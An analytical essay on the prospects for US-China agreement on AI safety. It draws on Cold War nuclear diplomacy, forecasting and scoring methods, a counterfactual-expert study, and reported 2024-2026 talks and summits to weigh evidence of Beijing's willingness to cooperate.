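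Verification looks harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test or a missile site, but software is easy to copy and hard to see. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that the difficulty could still be reduced to a level that has proved manageable in nuclear agreements, if inspectors concentrated on advanced chips and governments prepared the methods early. Chips are physical objects made by few firms, but they are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find than uranium. A stolen or published model can also run elsewhere.

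The burden of inspection might also fall mainly on the United States. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war over American progress. The two governments make a mostly one-directional agreement that lets China check that American development is moving slowly. The main difficulty in 1946 was the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors, but here it would be getting Washington to admit Chinese ones.

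Trade may be the largest difference. In 1945 Washington could withhold aid from Moscow, and Zaidi and Dafoe think Truman's cancellation of it may have hardened Soviet attitudes. The United States and China can do each other much more economic harm. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* reports that China supplies roughly 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and has already restricted exports of them. It also shows that economic pressure is hard to apply. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points from 2017 to 2024, but total imports kept growing as firms bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead.

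Trade gives Washington and Beijing something to lose from a breakdown and something to offer in a bargain, but also something to quarrel over during AI talks. According to *MAD problem*, the United States sent security officials and technical experts to Geneva in 2024, while China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on chip exports. The Soviet Union similarly tied the Austrian treaty to Trieste and then to Germany.

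### What is different about a claim concerning the present

A claim that Washington should approach Beijing about AI now concerns a choice that is still open, so it has to be judged without the kind of internal papers that were the best sources for the Cold War cases, such as the ministry drafts on Austria. Nobody outside Beijing can expect to read the Chinese equivalents for decades. In that respect, observers in 2026 know less about Chinese intentions than historians now know about Stalin's.

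Analysts judging AI proposals today have two compensating advantages over historians. Hindsight bias cannot distort their estimates, because nobody knows the outcome yet. American negotiators can also put a question to Beijing and record the reply, whereas historians can only infer how Stalin would have answered Stimson.

Forecasters can also record their predictions and see who was right. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10 per cent chance, and an optimist 60 per cent, that the two governments will publish a jointly agreed method for testing AI models by the end of 2027. A standard score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the governments publish the method, the sceptic scores 0.81 and the optimist 0.16. If they don't, the scores are 0.01 and 0.36 respectively. One question proves little,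 but scores on twenty would show whose general view of Beijing deserves more trust.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. For example, a forecast that Beijing would admit inspectors if Washington offered to admit Chinese ones can't be scored unless Washington makes the offer. If it never does, the forecast becomes another counterfactual, and in thirty years historians may be arguing about it as they now argue about 1945.

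### A method for testing supposed turning points

Americans already argue about missed chances with China. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (2021), Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (the psychologist who studied how experts treat close calls) proposed a way to examine such claims. Since they could not rerun history, they asked how much a change to the past would alter what analysts think of the present and expect of the future.

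1. They interviewed 15 experts on US-China relations and read the work of many more.
2. They sorted opinion into four schools, according to how aggressive each thought China's intentions were and how strong its capabilities. They summarised each school in an essay of 800 words and then in 80.
3. They turned the opinions into probabilities. The most worried school, for example, was 80 per cent confident that China was "more aggressive", and the least worried 30 per cent.
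4. They estimated the probability each school would give to five possible futures, including a Chinese military attack within ten years and cooperation to mutual benefit.
5. They changed the past in four ways that the experts had raised. In one, Washington had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences. In another, America had not invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.
6. They used a Bayesian net, a model that revises linked probabilities when one of them changes, to produce 80 new forecasts.

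The forecasts changed little, and no event went from likely to unlikely. With a better-defended Taiwan, the most worried school's estimate of a Chinese attack fell from 39 to 32 per cent. Without the two wars, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan fell by 3 points. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that experts may be arguing over "red herring hinges", events that look like turning points but were not.

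The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It was a pilot, and they estimated the experts' probabilities from interviews and writings instead of asking for them, so they may have misread people. They might also have chosen the wrong events, since they left out the trade war and China's entry into the World Trade Organization. More basically, the method measures what analysts believe, so if all four schools misunderstand Beijing, the forecasts will be consistent and wrong. All four changes were to American policy, so the exercise could not show whether a different choice in Beijing would have mattered more.

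The method is still useful in arguments about AI because it makes people say in advance what would change their minds. The table below uses invented figures. The sceptic starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that Beijing would accept limits on AI that others could check, and the optimist starts at 50 per cent.

| What Beijing does | Chance if it is willing | Chance if it is not | The sceptic's 10% becomes | The optimist's 50% becomes |
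|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a general statement on AI safety | 90% | 80% | 11% | 53% |
| Lets foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre | 50% | 5% | 53% | 91% |
| Refuses such an inspection when asked | 50% | 95% | 6% | 34% |

A general statement is almost no evidence that a government is willing, because an unwilling one would probably sign it too. The request for an inspection is informative whether Beijing accepts or refuses. People will dispute the percentages, but they can do so before Beijing answers, when nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

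### Evidence about Beijing's willingness

Washington has already approached Beijing once, at Geneva in 2024, and Beijing's conduct there is evidence against its willingness to cooperate. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though neither government had much reason to give up that control. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment argued that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy with China, but that 2026 was a much better time than 2024. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* notes that Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks in July 2026.

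Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese state agency's report on Xi's September visit to Washington, announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more practical plan, in which the dialogue would share testing methods and the channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents. Exchanging views would commit Beijing to less than sharing methods, and it remains to be seen which the dialogue will involve.

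Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account, in which both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. At Geneva, Beijing had made chip controls a condition for talking about safety. If Bessent's account is right, Beijing has since agreed to something while the controls were getting stricter. In the Austrian case, the best early sign was Molotov's decision to drop the demand that had blocked the treaty. The Shenzhen agreement resembles that decision, though on a much smaller matter, and a promise about human involvement is easy to make and hard to check.

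Several future acts would tell observers more. These would count in favour of Beijing's willingness:

- It sends technical experts to the dialogue and lets them discuss test results for Chinese models.
- It reports an incident that embarrasses it.
- It keeps the channel open during a quarrel over something else. In 2022 it ended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.
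- It accepts a limit on its own laboratories that foreigners can check.

These would count against it:

- It makes safety talks depend on chip exports again.
- It proposes broad bans but insists on a veto over how they are enforced, as Gromyko did in June 1946.
- It asks for American safety data and offers none of its own.

Speeches should count for little as evidence for or against a government's willingness to cooperate. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi spoke in Shenzhen of keeping the technology under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Beijing sounds more willing in these speeches, but it has good reason to sound that way when Washington is refusing.

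A refusal from Beijing would also be hard to interpret. Some Chinese commentators suspect that American laboratories use safety concerns to control the development of AI, or that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets. If the Chinese government believed this, it might turn down an offer it would otherwise want, which is the kind of failure Larson blamed on distrust. Bessent's remark that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" could also make a deal less likely, because American officials who expect to stay ahead see less reason to bargain. The remark may be true, but Groves was just as confident about Soviet industry.

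Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An American negotiator could ask there, in private, whether each country would let the other's experts run the same tests on one of its AI models. Asking would risk little if the tests avoided sensitive capabilities, and a government that only wanted to look cooperative would have some reason to refuse.
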